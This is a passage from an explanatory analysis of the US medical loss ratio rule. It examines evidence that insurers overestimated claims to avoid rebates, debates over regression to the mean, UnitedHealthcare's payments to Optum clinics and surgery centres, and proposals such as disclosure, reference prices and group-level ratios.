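Each report covers three years, so insurers report the same year's claims more than once, and researchers can compare the first figure with later ones. Aetna, for example, first estimated its 2011 large-group claims in Ohio at $86.8 million. Two years later it reported $88.3 million, so its first estimate was $1.5 million too low.

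*Accounting-Based Regulation* (Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk 2018, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2021) uses such corrections to test whether insurers overestimated when they had a rebate to avoid. Its sample covers several hundred insurers from 2003 to 2014. *Health Plans on ACA Exchanges May Be Underpaying MLR Rebates* (Small 2021) reports that 63 percent of insurers with an incentive to overestimate did so, compared with 49 percent of those without one. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk inferred from the gap that about 14 percent of insurers with the incentive had manipulated their estimates.

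That figure could be too low because it counts only insurers that would otherwise have estimated too low. Insurers that were going to overestimate anyway could also have exaggerated. If they did so at the same rate, about 27 percent of insurers with the incentive exaggerated (14 out of the 51 in every 100 that would not otherwise have overestimated). The data also can't show which insurers exaggerated. Van Buskirk says in Fisher College of Business' *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits* that a single overestimate could be deliberate or an honest mistake.

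By the study's estimate, overestimates reduced rebates in the sample by $219 million over five years, or about 10 percent. The college also puts the reduction for all insurers over the same period at roughly $400 million. This looks too high, because rebates for the rule's first five years came to about $2.8 billion, and 10 percent of that is $280 million. The $400 million figure would fit the $4 billion in rebates for 2011 to 2017 reported in the American Accounting Association's *Study* (2021), a press release about the research.

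Plummer and Wempe found a similar effect in federal reports for 2011 to 2013. They studied 1,951 pools, each covering one insurer's business in one market in one state, and compared the first estimate of claims with the figure two years later. They then recalculated each pool's ratio using the later figure, to see whether the pool would have met the threshold with an accurate estimate.

| | Pools below the threshold | Pools more than 10 points above it |
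|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 23% | 26% |
| Average effect of estimates on the ratio, compared with other pools | +0.28 points | −0.61 points |
| Equivalent for the $100m insurer | $270,000 too high | $580,000 too low |

They estimate that overestimates reduced rebates by $190 million to $325 million over the three years, or 10 to 17 percent of the $1.9 billion that insurers paid. This range doesn't count the excess rebates paid by insurers that estimated too low, so customers' net loss was smaller.

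The two studies differ on which insurers overestimated. Eastman and colleagues found the strongest evidence of overestimation at publicly traded insurers, particularly those with poor financial reporting, and found no effect in the small-group market. Plummer and Wempe found no greater tendency to overestimate at publicly traded insurers, and their result is weakest in the individual market, where it isn't statistically significant.

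### Could these be honest mistakes?

An insurer might honestly expect its ratio to be 80.4 percent, but end up at 79.8 because the last bills are lower than expected. A researcher who sorts insurers by their final ratio will count this one as having owed a rebate and overestimated its claims. An insurer whose last bills are unexpectedly high will end up further above the threshold and seem to have underestimated its claims. Honest mistakes could therefore produce both of the differences in the table.

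Plummer and Wempe recognise a version of this problem. They reran their analysis using the rank of each error instead of its size, and got the same results. But using ranks doesn't solve the problem, because an honest overestimate would still put an insurer in the group below the threshold.

The evidence on profits is more convincing. Pools that would have made a small loss underestimated their claims more than pools with large losses. If these were honest mistakes, the pools with the largest losses should have underestimated the most, since unexpectedly high bills cause losses. This suggests that managers adjust estimates to reach a target, although the target here is breaking even.

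Data from before 2011 make it easier to distinguish manipulation from error, because honest mistakes would have produced the same pattern in those years, when insurers had no federal rebates to avoid. Eastman and colleagues' sample includes those years, so their study can make this distinction better than Plummer and Wempe's, which has no data from before 2011.

Either way, customers lose the rebate. The rule doesn't require an insurer to recalculate it even if the mistake was honest.

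### Does the minimum pull high spenders down?

A minimum is supposed to raise the lowest ratios and leave the rest alone. It becomes a target if insurers that would have spent more cut their spending to get closer to it. If three insurers of equal size with ratios of 74, 84 and 90 percent all moved to 80 percent, they would all comply, but their average ratio would fall from 82.7 to 80 percent.

Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, argue that insurers did something like this. They followed more than 2,000 pools from 2011 to 2015 and found that pools below the minimum tended to raise their ratios and those above it to lower them. They concluded that insurers with high ratios were using up their "cushions" to increase profits. Fifty-two percent of the pools below the minimum in a given year later complied, and 14 percent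 of compliant pools later fell short.

The rule gave insurers no obvious reason to lower their ratios. An insurer that spent 88 percent of premiums on claims in 2010 was already free to spend less. An official minimum may have made 80 percent look acceptable. Plummer and Wempe note that officials reviewing large premium increases consider whether the insurer complies with the ratio, so an insurer well above the minimum might expect an easier review.

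The simpler explanation is regression to the mean. Insurers' ratios tend to return to their usual levels after an unusually good or bad year, which would look like movement towards the minimum from both sides. The same effect also weakened the early studies of the rule.

Cicala and colleagues found that lasting differences between insurers accounted for 70 percent of the variation in individual-market ratios before the rule. This implies that an insurer 10 points from the average in one year would typically be about 7 points from it in another, even if it changed nothing.

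The number of pools crossing the threshold also fits random variation, which would move about as many up as down. If 23 of every 100 pools fall short, as in Plummer and Wempe's sample, and 52 percent of those cross the threshold, about 12 pools move up. If 14 percent of the other 77 cross it, about 11 move down. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different years.

Chance could also explain why claims moved these ratios more than premiums did, since insurers set premiums in advance and most of the random variation is in claims. The study can't show whether ratios moved differently before the rule, because the federal reports begin in 2011.

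If the minimum had led insurers above it to spend less, their ratios should have fallen towards it. Cicala and colleagues compared the distributions of ratios for 2010 and 2013 and found very little movement above the threshold. According to Zhao, the average individual-market ratio then reached 92.9 percent in 2016, well above the minimum, while insurers were still charging too little. Hall and McCue (2019), in *How the ACA's Medical Loss Ratio Rule Protects Consumers and Insurers*, attribute the low prices partly to strong competition.

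### The cluster near 80 percent

There is much stronger evidence that the minimum raised the ratios of insurers that had been below it. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of people with individual coverage whose insurers were below 80 percent fell from 52 to 30 percent, and a new cluster formed close to 80 percent. There was far less clustering there from 2005 to 2010.

Chance wouldn't produce such a cluster, because insurers would return to their own usual ratios rather than to a shared one. Cicala and colleagues also checked for chance by using insurers' ratios from 2006 to 2008 to predict which would be below the threshold in 2009 and 2010. An insurer whose ratio was low by chance in the later period would probably not have had a low ratio by chance in the earlier one too. With this method, they estimated that the rule raised affected insurers' ratios by 8.3 points and their claims by 9.6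 percent, slightly more than in the main analysis.

But the cluster doesn't show that insurers hit the legal minimum exactly. The distribution uses the simple ratio of claims to premiums, and an insurer at 80 percent under the federal formula would usually be several points lower on this measure. The distribution also counts people instead of companies, so a few large insurers could account for much of the cluster.

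### Real spending or accounting?

Most of the increase in ratios seems to have come from real spending on claims. Affected insurers in the individual market raised their ratios by about 7 points. Plummer and Wempe found an average overestimate of 0.28 points, which would account for about 4 percent of that increase even if the entire overestimate was deliberate.

Adding reserves and bonuses to doctors still leaves most of the increase in claims unexplained. Both are among the adjustments in which Cicala and colleagues looked for relabelling. In the individual market, these adjustments together raised claims by 3.9 percent at insurers that would otherwise have owed a rebate and by 1.4 percent at the rest. Manipulating them, including by relabelling overhead, could therefore account for at most the difference of 2.5 percentage points, well below the estimated 7 percent rise in claims.

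Accounting matters more for insurers that are already close to the threshold. An insurer that starts at 71 percent can't make up the difference with estimates, because its unpaid bills are too small. But one at 79.8 percent needs only another 0.2 points, which is less than the average overestimate.

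## Can an insurer that owns clinics and pharmacies meet the ratio by paying itself?

In principle, it can. If an insurer's parent company also owns a clinic, the insurer can pay the clinic more for the same care and report the extra as claims, while the parent keeps the money. The largest American insurers now buy a great deal from their own clinics and pharmacies, but the evidence that they overpay is mixed. One study found that UnitedHealthcare, the largest of them, pays its own doctors unusually well, and another found that it pays its own surgery centres unusually little. Neither study shows that the ratio was the reason.

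### How the payment works

The hypothetical insurer with $100 million in premiums had $73 million in claims and owed a rebate of about $2 million. Suppose its parent company owns a clinic that treats many of its customers, and the insurer starts paying the clinic $2 million more a year for the same treatment.

| | Original accounts | Pays an outside clinic $2m more | Pays its parent's clinic $2m more |
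|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | $73m | $75m | $75m |
| Quality improvement | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Ratio | 77.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Rebate | $2m | none | none |
| Insurer's administration and profit | $19m | $19m | $19m |
| Extra profit at the parent's clinic | none | none | $2m |
| Total for the parent | $19m | $19m | $21m |

(The table assumes that the higher price has applied for three years, so that averaging changes nothing.)

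The middle column shows ordinary cost padding, in which the money goes to somebody else. In the last column, the parent ends up with the $2 million that customers would have received as a rebate. This is possible because the ratio applies to the insurer and not to the group of companies it belongs to.

When an insurer pays a clinic or pharmacy owned by the same parent company, one subsidiary's expense is another's income, so the two cancel out when the parent adds up its results. Accountants call such payments "intercompany eliminations". They still count as medical spending under the ratio, according to reporting by the health news site STAT, summarised in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reports show health insurers skirt medical loss ratio rules* (2025).

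The parent gains exactly as much as it would by relabelling $2 million of overhead as quality improvement, but an examiner would find it harder to object. The clinic did treat the patients and send the bills, so the claims match the company's records. To show that the price was too high, the examiner would have to know what an unrelated clinic would have charged. The insurer can also pay the higher price every year without ever having to correct it, whereas the advantage from overestimating unpaid bills wears off.

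The more care the insurer already buys from its own group, the less it has to raise its transfer price. If 17 percent of the $73 million in claims goes to related businesses, they receive $12.4 million, and the insurer has to pay them about 16 percent more to add $2 million. If their share is only 5 percent, it has to pay them 55 percent more, which would be much easier to notice.

Patients can lose more than the rebate. Suppose they pay a fifth of each bill. To add $2 million to the insurer's claims, the clinic has to charge $2.5 million more, and patients pay the other $500,000. The parent then has $21.5 million.

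Self-payment could also prevent some of the waste that the ratio encourages. The insurer with $80 million in claims, exactly at the threshold, had no reason to spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of unnecessary treatment. If it owns a clinic, it can spend the $1 million, save $3 million at outside hospitals, and pay its own clinic $3 million more. Its claims are still $80 million, and the parent is $2 million better off. The unnecessary treatment stops, but customers pay the same premiums. Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* makes a similar point, that inflated internal prices could reduce real spending on claims if they replace other ways of meeting the ratio.

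Medicare Advantage plans have more to gain from this, because they face harsher penalties for falling short of the ratio. The American Institutes for Research (2026) warns that integrated companies could use high internal payments to avoid those penalties.

### How much do insurers buy from their own group?

When Congress wrote the rule, few insurers owned many medical providers. Kaiser Permanente, which has its own hospitals and doctors, was the main exception. Daniel Arnold, an economist at Brown University, said on Health Affairs' podcast *A Health Podyssey* that he can see why lawmakers missed the problem, because there were hardly any examples of it around 2010.

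In 2019, UnitedHealthcare sent 17 percent of its medical spending to related businesses, more than double the share in 2016, according to Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules*. At CVS/Aetna the share was about 13 percent, five times what it had been. These figures come from accounts that cover all of an insurer's business, including employer and individual policies, though researchers usually quote them in discussions of Medicare Advantage.

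These shares can grow without insurers changing what they buy or what they pay for it. CVS, the pharmacy chain, completed its merger with Aetna in November 2018. The money Aetna was already paying CVS then became payments to a related business, even if every price stayed the same.

The sums have since become very large. Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance* uses 2025 company accounts to show how much of each business's revenue came from other parts of the same group. Several of these businesses are pharmacy benefit managers, which run the drug coverage in insurance plans.

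| Business | Parent | Revenue | From related businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optum Health (clinics and doctors) | UnitedHealth Group | $100.5bn | $63.6bn (63%) |
| Optum Rx (drug benefits) | UnitedHealth Group | $154.6bn | $96.9bn (63%) |
| Pharmacies and shops | CVS | $139.4bn | $45.6bn (33%) |
| CarelonRx (drug benefits) | Elevance | $43.4bn | $18.9bn (44%) |
| Health services | Elevance | $28.3bn | $21.2bn (75%) |
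| Clinics, pharmacies and home care | Humana | $22.5bn | $17.7bn (79%) |

These percentages are shares of the supplier's income, so they can't be compared with the 17 percent figure for 2019, which is a share of UnitedHealthcare's spending. Some of that income comes from related businesses that aren't insurers, and some is payment for things that don't count as claims.

Most of these payments cover real costs, such as doctors' salaries and drugs. Brookings' study of Medicare Advantage spending cites margins of 4 to 7 percent at the largest pharmacy benefit managers in 2017, though the true margins may be higher. At the cited margins, the $96.9 billion that Optum Rx received from its own group would include roughly $4 billion to $7 billion of profit.

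The ratio does not limit the profit that clinics and pharmacies earn from an insurer with the same parent, but an independent supplier would also have earned a profit on the same work, and that would have counted towards the ratio too. Customers lose out if the parent uses its control of both companies to raise the price, but not merely because it receives the profit. The accounts show that UnitedHealth and its competitors have plenty of opportunity to raise prices this way, but they don't include the prices needed to tell whether it happens.

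### Do plans that buy from their own group spend more?

Insurers don't normally publish their transfer prices, so the Brookings researchers looked for indirect evidence. Medicare Advantage plans that buy more from companies in their own group should spend less per member if owning clinics makes care cheaper, but should appear to spend more if they are inflating their transfer prices.

The researchers used the accounts that insurers filed with state regulators for 2016 to 2019. For each insurer, they calculated the share of medical spending that went to related businesses and compared it with medical spending per Medicare member. They allowed for the year and for the insurer's state, parent company, size and share of business in Medicare. They also adjusted spending for how sick members appeared from their recorded diagnoses.

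Annual spending per member was about $140, or 1.4 percent, higher where the share going to related businesses was 10 percentage points higher. Adjusting for sickness reduced the difference to $105, or 1.2 percent, which was not quite statistically significant. Other versions of the analysis gave a difference of about 0.8 percent.

A 1.4 percent increase in claims would raise the average plan's ratio by 1.3 points, enough to bring a plan at 84 percent up to the threshold. It would also cut the average plan's own profit from $339 to $199 per member, though the parent could recover some or all of the difference through its clinics and pharmacies.

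This is weak evidence of inflated prices. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so a plan whose doctors see patients more often can have the same spending as one that pays its doctors more per visit. Parent companies may also have bought clinics in places where care was already becoming more expensive. The researchers describe their result as an association and say a causal analysis would need the transfer prices.

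The study also found that plans that bought a lot from related businesses generally had lower ratios than plans that bought little, which seems at first to contradict the theory that self-payment raises the ratio. In 2019, plans that sent more than 10 percent of their spending to related businesses had an average ratio within 1.3 points of the 85 percent threshold, while the average for all plans in the study was about 89 percent.

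The researchers suggest that integrated companies have more ways to manage how they incur and report costs. An integrated plan might let its ratio fall close to 85 percent because it can raise the ratio when necessary. But a plan that provided care more cheaply would also have a low ratio. The finding at least shows that integrated plans were, on average, close enough to the threshold to have a motive to raise their ratios.

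### Does UnitedHealthcare pay its own doctors more?

Direct evidence on prices became available only after federal rules made insurers publish what they pay each clinic and hospital. In November 2024, STAT reported that UnitedHealthcare paid more for common services at 13 of 16 practices belonging to its sister company, Optum, than at other practices in the same area. Brown University School of Public Health's *UnitedHealthcare pays more to its own physician practices than others, study finds* (2025) says STAT's report helped prompt Arnold and his colleague Brent Fulton to study the question on a larger scale.

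The prices that Arnold and Fulton (2025) compared in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* came from employer and individual insurance. The data set contained 385,434 prices for 14 common or expensive services at 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas, according to *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers* in Becker's ASC Review. The rival insurers were Aetna, Cigna and the Blue Cross Blue Shield companies.

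The study's main result is a gap of 17 percent, which news reports often describe as how much more UnitedHealthcare pays Optum than it pays other practices. The actual comparison is more complicated. UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62 percent more than rival insurers paid them, according to Healthcare Dive, but it also paid other practices 38 percent more than rivals did. The 17 percent is the first figure relative to the second:

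**(UnitedHealthcare's price ÷ rivals' price, at Optum) ÷ (UnitedHealthcare's price ÷ rivals' price, elsewhere) = 1.62 ÷ 1.38 = 1.17**

We get the same number by dividing what each insurer pays Optum by what it pays other practices, and then dividing UnitedHealthcare's ratio by its rivals' ratio.

Suppose rivals pay $100 for a visit at any practice. UnitedHealthcare then pays $138 at an independent practice and $162 at an Optum practice, which is 17 percent more. But if rivals pay $100 at independent practices and only $85 at Optum, UnitedHealthcare pays about $138 at both. The gap relative to what rivals pay is still 17 percent, because rivals get a discount at Optum that UnitedHealthcare doesn't.

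This measure is better than a simple comparison of prices. Optum's practices might be larger than others or in more expensive neighbourhoods, but rivals' prices would reflect that too. UnitedHealthcare might pay everyone more, but dividing by 1.38 removes that effect. The remaining difference is specific to UnitedHealthcare's payments to Optum. The medical loss ratio could explain it, but the measure can't distinguish that explanation from others.

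Arnold and Fulton tried to do so by looking at places where UnitedHealthcare had at least 25 percent of the insurance market. The gap there was 61 percent. Arnold argues that strong competition forces an insurer to spend well over the minimum on care, so the ratio should matter most where competition is weak. He calls the result "an MLR story" but says that data from more than one point in time would be more definitive.

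The 61 percent figure fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. A company trying to drive independent practices out of business would also do so where it was strongest. The gap would also widen if UnitedHealthcare used its size to pay independent practices less, even if it paid Optum the same. A more direct test would compare internal prices with medical loss ratios. If the rule is the cause, those prices should be highest where the insurer would otherwise fall below the threshold.

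Only 705 of the 385,434 prices were ones UnitedHealthcare paid to Optum, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*, and the 61 percent figure comes from a subset of those. Arnold and Fulton acknowledge that the results may not apply to other services. The data also consist of prices rather than payments, so they don't show how much UnitedHealthcare paid Optum in total or how much any insurer's ratio rose.

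UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong". It said that UnitedHealthcare pays Optum in line with other practices, that the researchers had picked their data selectively, and that their funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, had "known biases". It also pointed to the small number of prices and services the study examined.

The company's weakest argument was that it couldn't offer competitive plans if it paid Optum 17 percent more than other providers. An insurer that overpays an outside clinic has to recover the money through premiums, but when the same parent owns both, the parent can accept a lower profit from the insurer and a higher one from the clinic without changing the premium. The objection about sample size is more serious. It is a reason to doubt how large and widespread the gap is, but it doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare treats Optum like other providers.

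Arnold told Brown that the study doesn't accuse UnitedHealth of breaking the law, and he blames the way the rule is written. Healthcare Dive reported that when the study appeared, the Justice Department was conducting criminal and civil investigations of UnitedHealth that included the relationship between UnitedHealthcare and Optum.

### Why do the surgery centres show the opposite?

Optum also owns about 300 surgery centres, where patients have operations that don't require a night in hospital. A study in the September 2026 issue of *Health Affairs* compared what insurers paid these centres in 2023 for colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) and arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on a joint). The prices are facility fees, which pay for the use of the centre. The first four rows come from Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*,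 and the last three are calculated from them using Arnold and Fulton's measure.

| | Colonoscopy | Arthroscopy |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare pays its own centres | $1,690 | $4,401 |
| Rivals pay UnitedHealthcare's centres | $3,315 | $5,840 |
| UnitedHealthcare pays other centres | $2,618 | $5,463 |
| Rivals pay other centres | $3,502 | $7,149 |
| UnitedHealthcare's price ÷ rivals' price, at its own centres | 0.51 | 0.75 |
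| UnitedHealthcare's price ÷ rivals' price, at other centres | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Relative measure (1.17 for doctors) | 0.68 | 0.99 |

UnitedHealthcare paid its own centres 32 percent less for colonoscopies than expected from its prices elsewhere, but did not treat them differently for arthroscopies. Low internal prices reduce reported claims, so an insurer trying to raise its ratio would pay its own centres more than expected, not less.

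Part of the difference may come from what rival insurers pay. Researchers at Cornell University used claims from 2015 to 2018 to study 24 surgery centres that Optum had bought, and found that prices for rival insurers rose 11 percent after the purchases. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers attributed the increase to the centres' stronger bargaining position as part of a large network. SCA Health, the Optum company that runs the centres, told Becker's that the study used narrow data and a limited number of markets.

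If Optum charges rivals more, UnitedHealthcare's price looks low by comparison. Removing an 11 percent increase from rivals' prices at Optum's centres raises the measure from 0.68 to 0.76 for colonoscopy and from 0.99 to 1.09 for arthroscopy. This adjustment is probably too large, because most of the increase that the Cornell researchers found was in doctors' fees. Even an adjustment this large can't explain the low price of colonoscopies, but it does make the arthroscopy result hard to interpret. If Optum's doctors also charge rival insurers more because they belong to Optum, Arnold and Fulton's 17 percent is too low for the same reason.

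UnitedHealthcare paid independent practices 38 percent more than its rivals did but paid independent surgery centres about 25 percent less, so its position as a buyer seems to differ between the two kinds of care. The relative measure allows for such differences, but they suggest that a result for one type of care may not hold for another.

An insurer also has a good commercial reason to keep its surgery centres' prices low. The same operation usually costs more in a hospital's outpatient department, so the insurer saves money when patients go to a surgery centre instead. Patients who pay part of the bill have more reason to choose the centre if its price is low. Visits to a doctor's office have no such expensive alternative, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

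A company could raise its ratio without overpaying for everything, so low prices at surgery centres don't rule out self-payment through doctors or pharmacies. But the theory becomes hard to test if only high prices count as evidence. The total across all services matters more than any single service. If UnitedHealthcare overpays its doctors by less than it underpays its surgery centres, its ratio is lower than it would be at market prices. Neither study provides that total or covers drugs, which account for the largest internal payments.

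### Other reasons for owning clinics and paying them more

Insurers had reasons unrelated to the ratio for buying clinics. Kaiser had combined insurance and care long before the Affordable Care Act, and in 2016 it spent over 60 percent of its medical budget within its own organisation. *Market landscape and insurer–provider integration*, a study of surgery centres, notes that combining the two could benefit patients, particularly if the clinic receives a fixed amount per patient, because the people providing care then also bear its cost.

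Common ownership can also remove one layer of profit. Suppose a clinic spends $80 to provide a visit and charges $100 for it. An outside insurer has to treat the visit as a $100 expense when it sets its premiums. An insurer with the same owner as the clinic can treat it as an $80 expense, so it may be able to attract more customers with lower premiums. This is a reason to own the clinic, but not to pay it more than the market price.

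A company that wholly owns both businesses shouldn't normally care what one charges the other. A high internal price makes sense only if it affects somebody outside the company. Under the ratio, one such person is the customer who would otherwise get a rebate, and this is the best argument for Arnold's interpretation. But a high internal price can affect other outsiders too.

Self-funded employers are one possibility, because UnitedHealthcare pays their workers' bills with the employers' money. If the prices in Arnold and Fulton's data also apply to these employers, a high price for an Optum visit moves money from the employer to UnitedHealth. The company would gain from this even without the medical loss ratio, which doesn't cover self-funded plans.

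Optum has about 90,000 "aligned" doctors, roughly a tenth of the doctors in the country. Arnold recalls UnitedHealth's chief executive telling Congress that only about 10,000 of them were employees and the rest had some other financial arrangement. When UnitedHealthcare pays more to a practice that Optum doesn't own, some of the money leaves the group. The company might do this to recruit or keep doctors, but it would be an expensive way to avoid a rebate.

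Arnold and Fulton also consider whether UnitedHealth is trying to weaken independent practices by giving Optum more money and sending it more patients. Arnold thinks this is less important for now because Optum is large enough in only a few local markets to do without other insurers' patients. Optum had only 2.71 percent of the national primary care market in 2023, though its share in Snohomish County, Washington, was 44.9 percent, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Insurers' physician ownership*. A parent company can also support its clinics by investing in them, so it doesn't need to pay them high prices for this purpose. Paying independent practices less would hurt those practices more directly.

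In Medicare Advantage, an insurer can gain from owning doctors because the government pays more for patients with more recorded illnesses. Brown University School of Public Health's *When UnitedHealth bought doctor practices, Medicare Advantage spending rose* (2026) describes a working paper that used Medicare records from 2016 to 2022 to compare more than 200 practices, before and after UnitedHealth bought them, with similar practices it didn't buy. Doctors at the acquired practices began recording more conditions, but the researchers found no evidence that their patients were sicker. The patients were also no less likely to go to hospital or an emergency department. The purchases were associated with about $265 million in extra Medicare payments in 2022.

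Most of the extra money went to rival insurers, because the practices continued to treat those insurers' members. UnitedHealth gains from those payments only if its practices receive a share of them, so the finding is less straightforward evidence of a motive than it appears from the total.

Extra diagnoses also make it more valuable for an insurer to pay its own clinics. Consider a Medicare plan with $100 million in revenue and $86 million in claims, ignoring taxes and quality improvement. Its ratio is 86 percent, above the 85 percent minimum, so it owes nothing. If its doctors record more illnesses and the government pays 5 percent more, revenue rises to $105 million but the cost of care stays the same. The ratio falls to 81.9 percent, and the plan has to return $3.25 million of the extra $5 million. If the plan instead pays its own clinics $3.25 million more, the ratio returns to 85 percent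 and the parent company keeps the whole $5 million.

This might help explain why the plans in the Brookings study that bought most from their own group had ratios so close to the minimum. Recording more diagnoses would have raised their revenue and lowered their ratios, while higher internal prices would have kept the ratios from falling below 85 percent. But plans that had cut the cost of care and paid their clinics the market price could have had the same ratios.

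## What has been tried or proposed to close the gaps?

Regulators have tightened the definition of quality improvement, but no federal rule limits how much an insurer can report as claims when it pays a clinic owned by the same parent company. Proposals to address these payments range from publishing more figures to making companies sell their clinics. Other bills would raise the threshold, which could make the workarounds more valuable to insurers.

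### Publishing more figures

Between 2022 and 2024, the federal government asked four times for public comments on vertical integration in health insurance, where an insurer and its suppliers have the same owner, according to the Center for American Progress. The last request came in a November 2024 proposal for Medicare Advantage. Becker's *CMS pitches major Medicare Advantage changes* quotes CMS asking for changes to the medical loss ratio that would help "address concerns surrounding vertical integration". The Center says no significant action followed.

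Medicare Advantage insurers' bids to CMS already describe the services they buy from related businesses and how the prices compare with what they would otherwise pay, according to *Payer-Provider Vertical Integration*, a review of policy options by the American Institutes for Research. One option is to make insurers publish this information.

H.R. 9644, the Medicare Advantage MLR Transparency Act, would not go that far. The House Ways and Means Committee's summary of the bill, *H.R. 9644, Medicare Advantage MLR Transparency Act*, says insurers are "gaming the system through excessive vertical integration". But the bill's text, in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9644* (2026), only requires each plan to publish its revenue, claims, other costs, and the gap between the ratio's numerator and denominator, starting in 2029. The ratio applies to a whole contract,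 which can include several plans, so the new figures could reveal a very profitable plan that the contract's average had hidden. But if an insurer overpaid its own clinic by $2 million, the figures would just show $2 million more in claims.

One amendment would have made plans disclose their ownership and their payments to affiliated companies. The House Ways and Means Committee rejected it in July 2026 by 25 votes to 15, on party lines, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). The amendment also covered brokers' pay and penalties for poor data, so members may have had other reasons to oppose it. The committee then approved the bill by 42 votes to none.

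A less prominent part of the bill may be more useful. From 2029, it would require insurers to include the price in the record of each treatment they already send to Medicare. Anyone with access to those records and a list of the clinics each insurer owns could compare prices at an insurer's own clinics with prices at other clinics.

A separate package, the Lower Costs, More Transparency Act (H.R. 9393), would require those prices from 2027. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *Energy and Commerce Committee Advances Broad Healthcare Transparency Package* (2026), which describes it as a sign of the committee's priorities for year-end negotiations. On 8 December, *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that Congress was still trying to pass a $20 billion health package. Bills that don't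 pass will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Even complete disclosure would not change any insurer's ratio, because payments to related businesses would still count in full. But regulators would need the information to limit how much of those payments counts.

### Counting payments only up to a reference price

Tax authorities already deal with a similar problem. A multinational company can move profit to a low-tax country by having its subsidiary there overcharge its other subsidiaries. The authorities therefore compare the internal price with an "arm's length" price, the price two unrelated companies would have agreed on.

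Such prices are often hard to find. Brookings argues that Medicare Advantage is an easier case, because its plans usually pay doctors and hospitals close to what traditional Medicare pays. CMS could therefore use Medicare's published fees as the reference. In the Center for American Progress's version, a plan that pays its own doctor $250 for a service Medicare prices at $100 would count only $100 towards the ratio.

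The table applies this to the insurer with $100 million in premiums. It assumes the insurer used to pay its parent company's clinic the reference price of $12.4 million and now pays $14.4 million for the same care.

| | Before the price rise | After it, under the current rule | After it, with a reference price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | $73m | $75m | $75m |
| Claims that count | $73m | $75m | $73m |
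| Ratio, including $1m of quality improvement | 77.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Rebate | $2m | none | $2m |
| Insurer's administration and profit | $19m | $19m | $17m |
| Extra profit at the clinic | none | $2m | $2m |
| Total for the parent | $19m | $21m | $19m |

The insurer can still pay its clinic the extra $2 million, but the rebate comes back and the parent gains nothing.

The result depends on setting the right reference price. For employer and individual insurance, the Center suggests a multiple of Medicare's fees, which someone would have to choose. If the reference price were 10 percent above what the clinic used to charge, the rebate would be only about $760,000 and the parent would keep $1.2 million of the increase.

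A reference price could also encourage some companies to charge more. UnitedHealthcare paid its own surgery centres $1,690 for a colonoscopy and other centres $2,618. With a reference price of $2,618, it could raise its internal price by 55 percent and count the full amount as medical spending. A limit on prices also would not stop a company's clinics from providing more treatment than patients need.

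Some internal payments have no price per treatment. An insurer may employ doctors on salaries, or pay a medical group a fixed share of each patient's premium and let the group pay its own doctors. The whole fixed payment counts as spending on care, even the part the group keeps as profit. AIR considers requiring a separate ratio for these payments, but warns that the requirement might encourage unnecessary treatment.

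Pharmacy benefit managers' charges are even harder to benchmark, because Medicare has no fee schedule for their services and the price of a drug depends on its manufacturer's discounts as well as the pharmacy's charge. The Center suggests using prices from contracts with independent managers. But few such contracts exist, because the three largest managers handle 80 percent of American prescription claims, according to figures from two senators reported by BenefitsPRO, and each belongs to a group that also owns a large insurer. Optum Rx earns over a third of its revenue outside its own group, so its charges to unrelated customers might offer another comparison.

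For these companies, Brookings proposes another tool from tax law, the advance pricing agreement. The insurer would propose a method for setting its internal prices, support it with financial records, and negotiate the terms with CMS. AIR expects that negotiating with every company would take a lot of staff and money.

CMS may also lack the legal power to regulate these prices. Medicare law forbids the agency from requiring a particular price structure, and AIR thinks Congress would probably have to change the law. A rule that limited only what counts toward the ratio might be easier to defend, because insurers could still pay more. CMS has not adopted either version.

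### Counting the supplier's costs instead of its price

Regulators could instead ignore the price and count only what the supplier spent. CMS already does this for quality improvement. According to Myers and Stauffer, its 2024 rule for Medicaid plans excludes a contractor's overhead and profit, just as it excludes the plan's own. The plan needs evidence, such as time studies, of how much staff time went to quality work. CMS chose not to list the excluded costs in the rule because it feared plans would treat anything missing from the list as allowed.

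This rule and the similar 2022 limit for commercial insurers stop an insurer from reporting a sister company's profit as quality improvement, but quality improvement is a small category. Suppose the hypothetical insurer bought all $1 million of its quality improvement from a sister company, and 20 percent of the price was overhead and profit. The rule would remove $200,000 from the numerator but would not affect the $12.4 million in claims that the insurer paid to the clinic.

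Extending the principle to claims would mean calculating the ratio for the whole corporate group. If the clinic spent $11.8 million treating the insurer's customers, that amount would count whether the insurer paid the clinic $12.4 million or $14.4 million. Raising the internal price wouldn't change the ratio, and regulators wouldn't need a reference price.

Regulators would still have to audit the clinic. Optum Health gets 37 percent of its revenue from outside its group, so somebody would have to divide its costs between UnitedHealthcare's patients and everyone else's. The parent could also move administrative staff from the insurer to the clinic and report their salaries as the cost of care.

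A group ratio would also treat integrated companies more strictly than insurers that buy care from outside clinics. An outside clinic's profit counts as part of its price, but the sister clinic's $600,000 profit would not. The insurer would therefore owe about $2.6 million if it used the sister clinic, instead of $2 million if it bought the same care at the same price from an outside clinic. Regulators could fix this by allowing the sister clinic a normal profit, but they would have to decide what is normal. None of the bills described here would create a group ratio.

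### Banning common ownership

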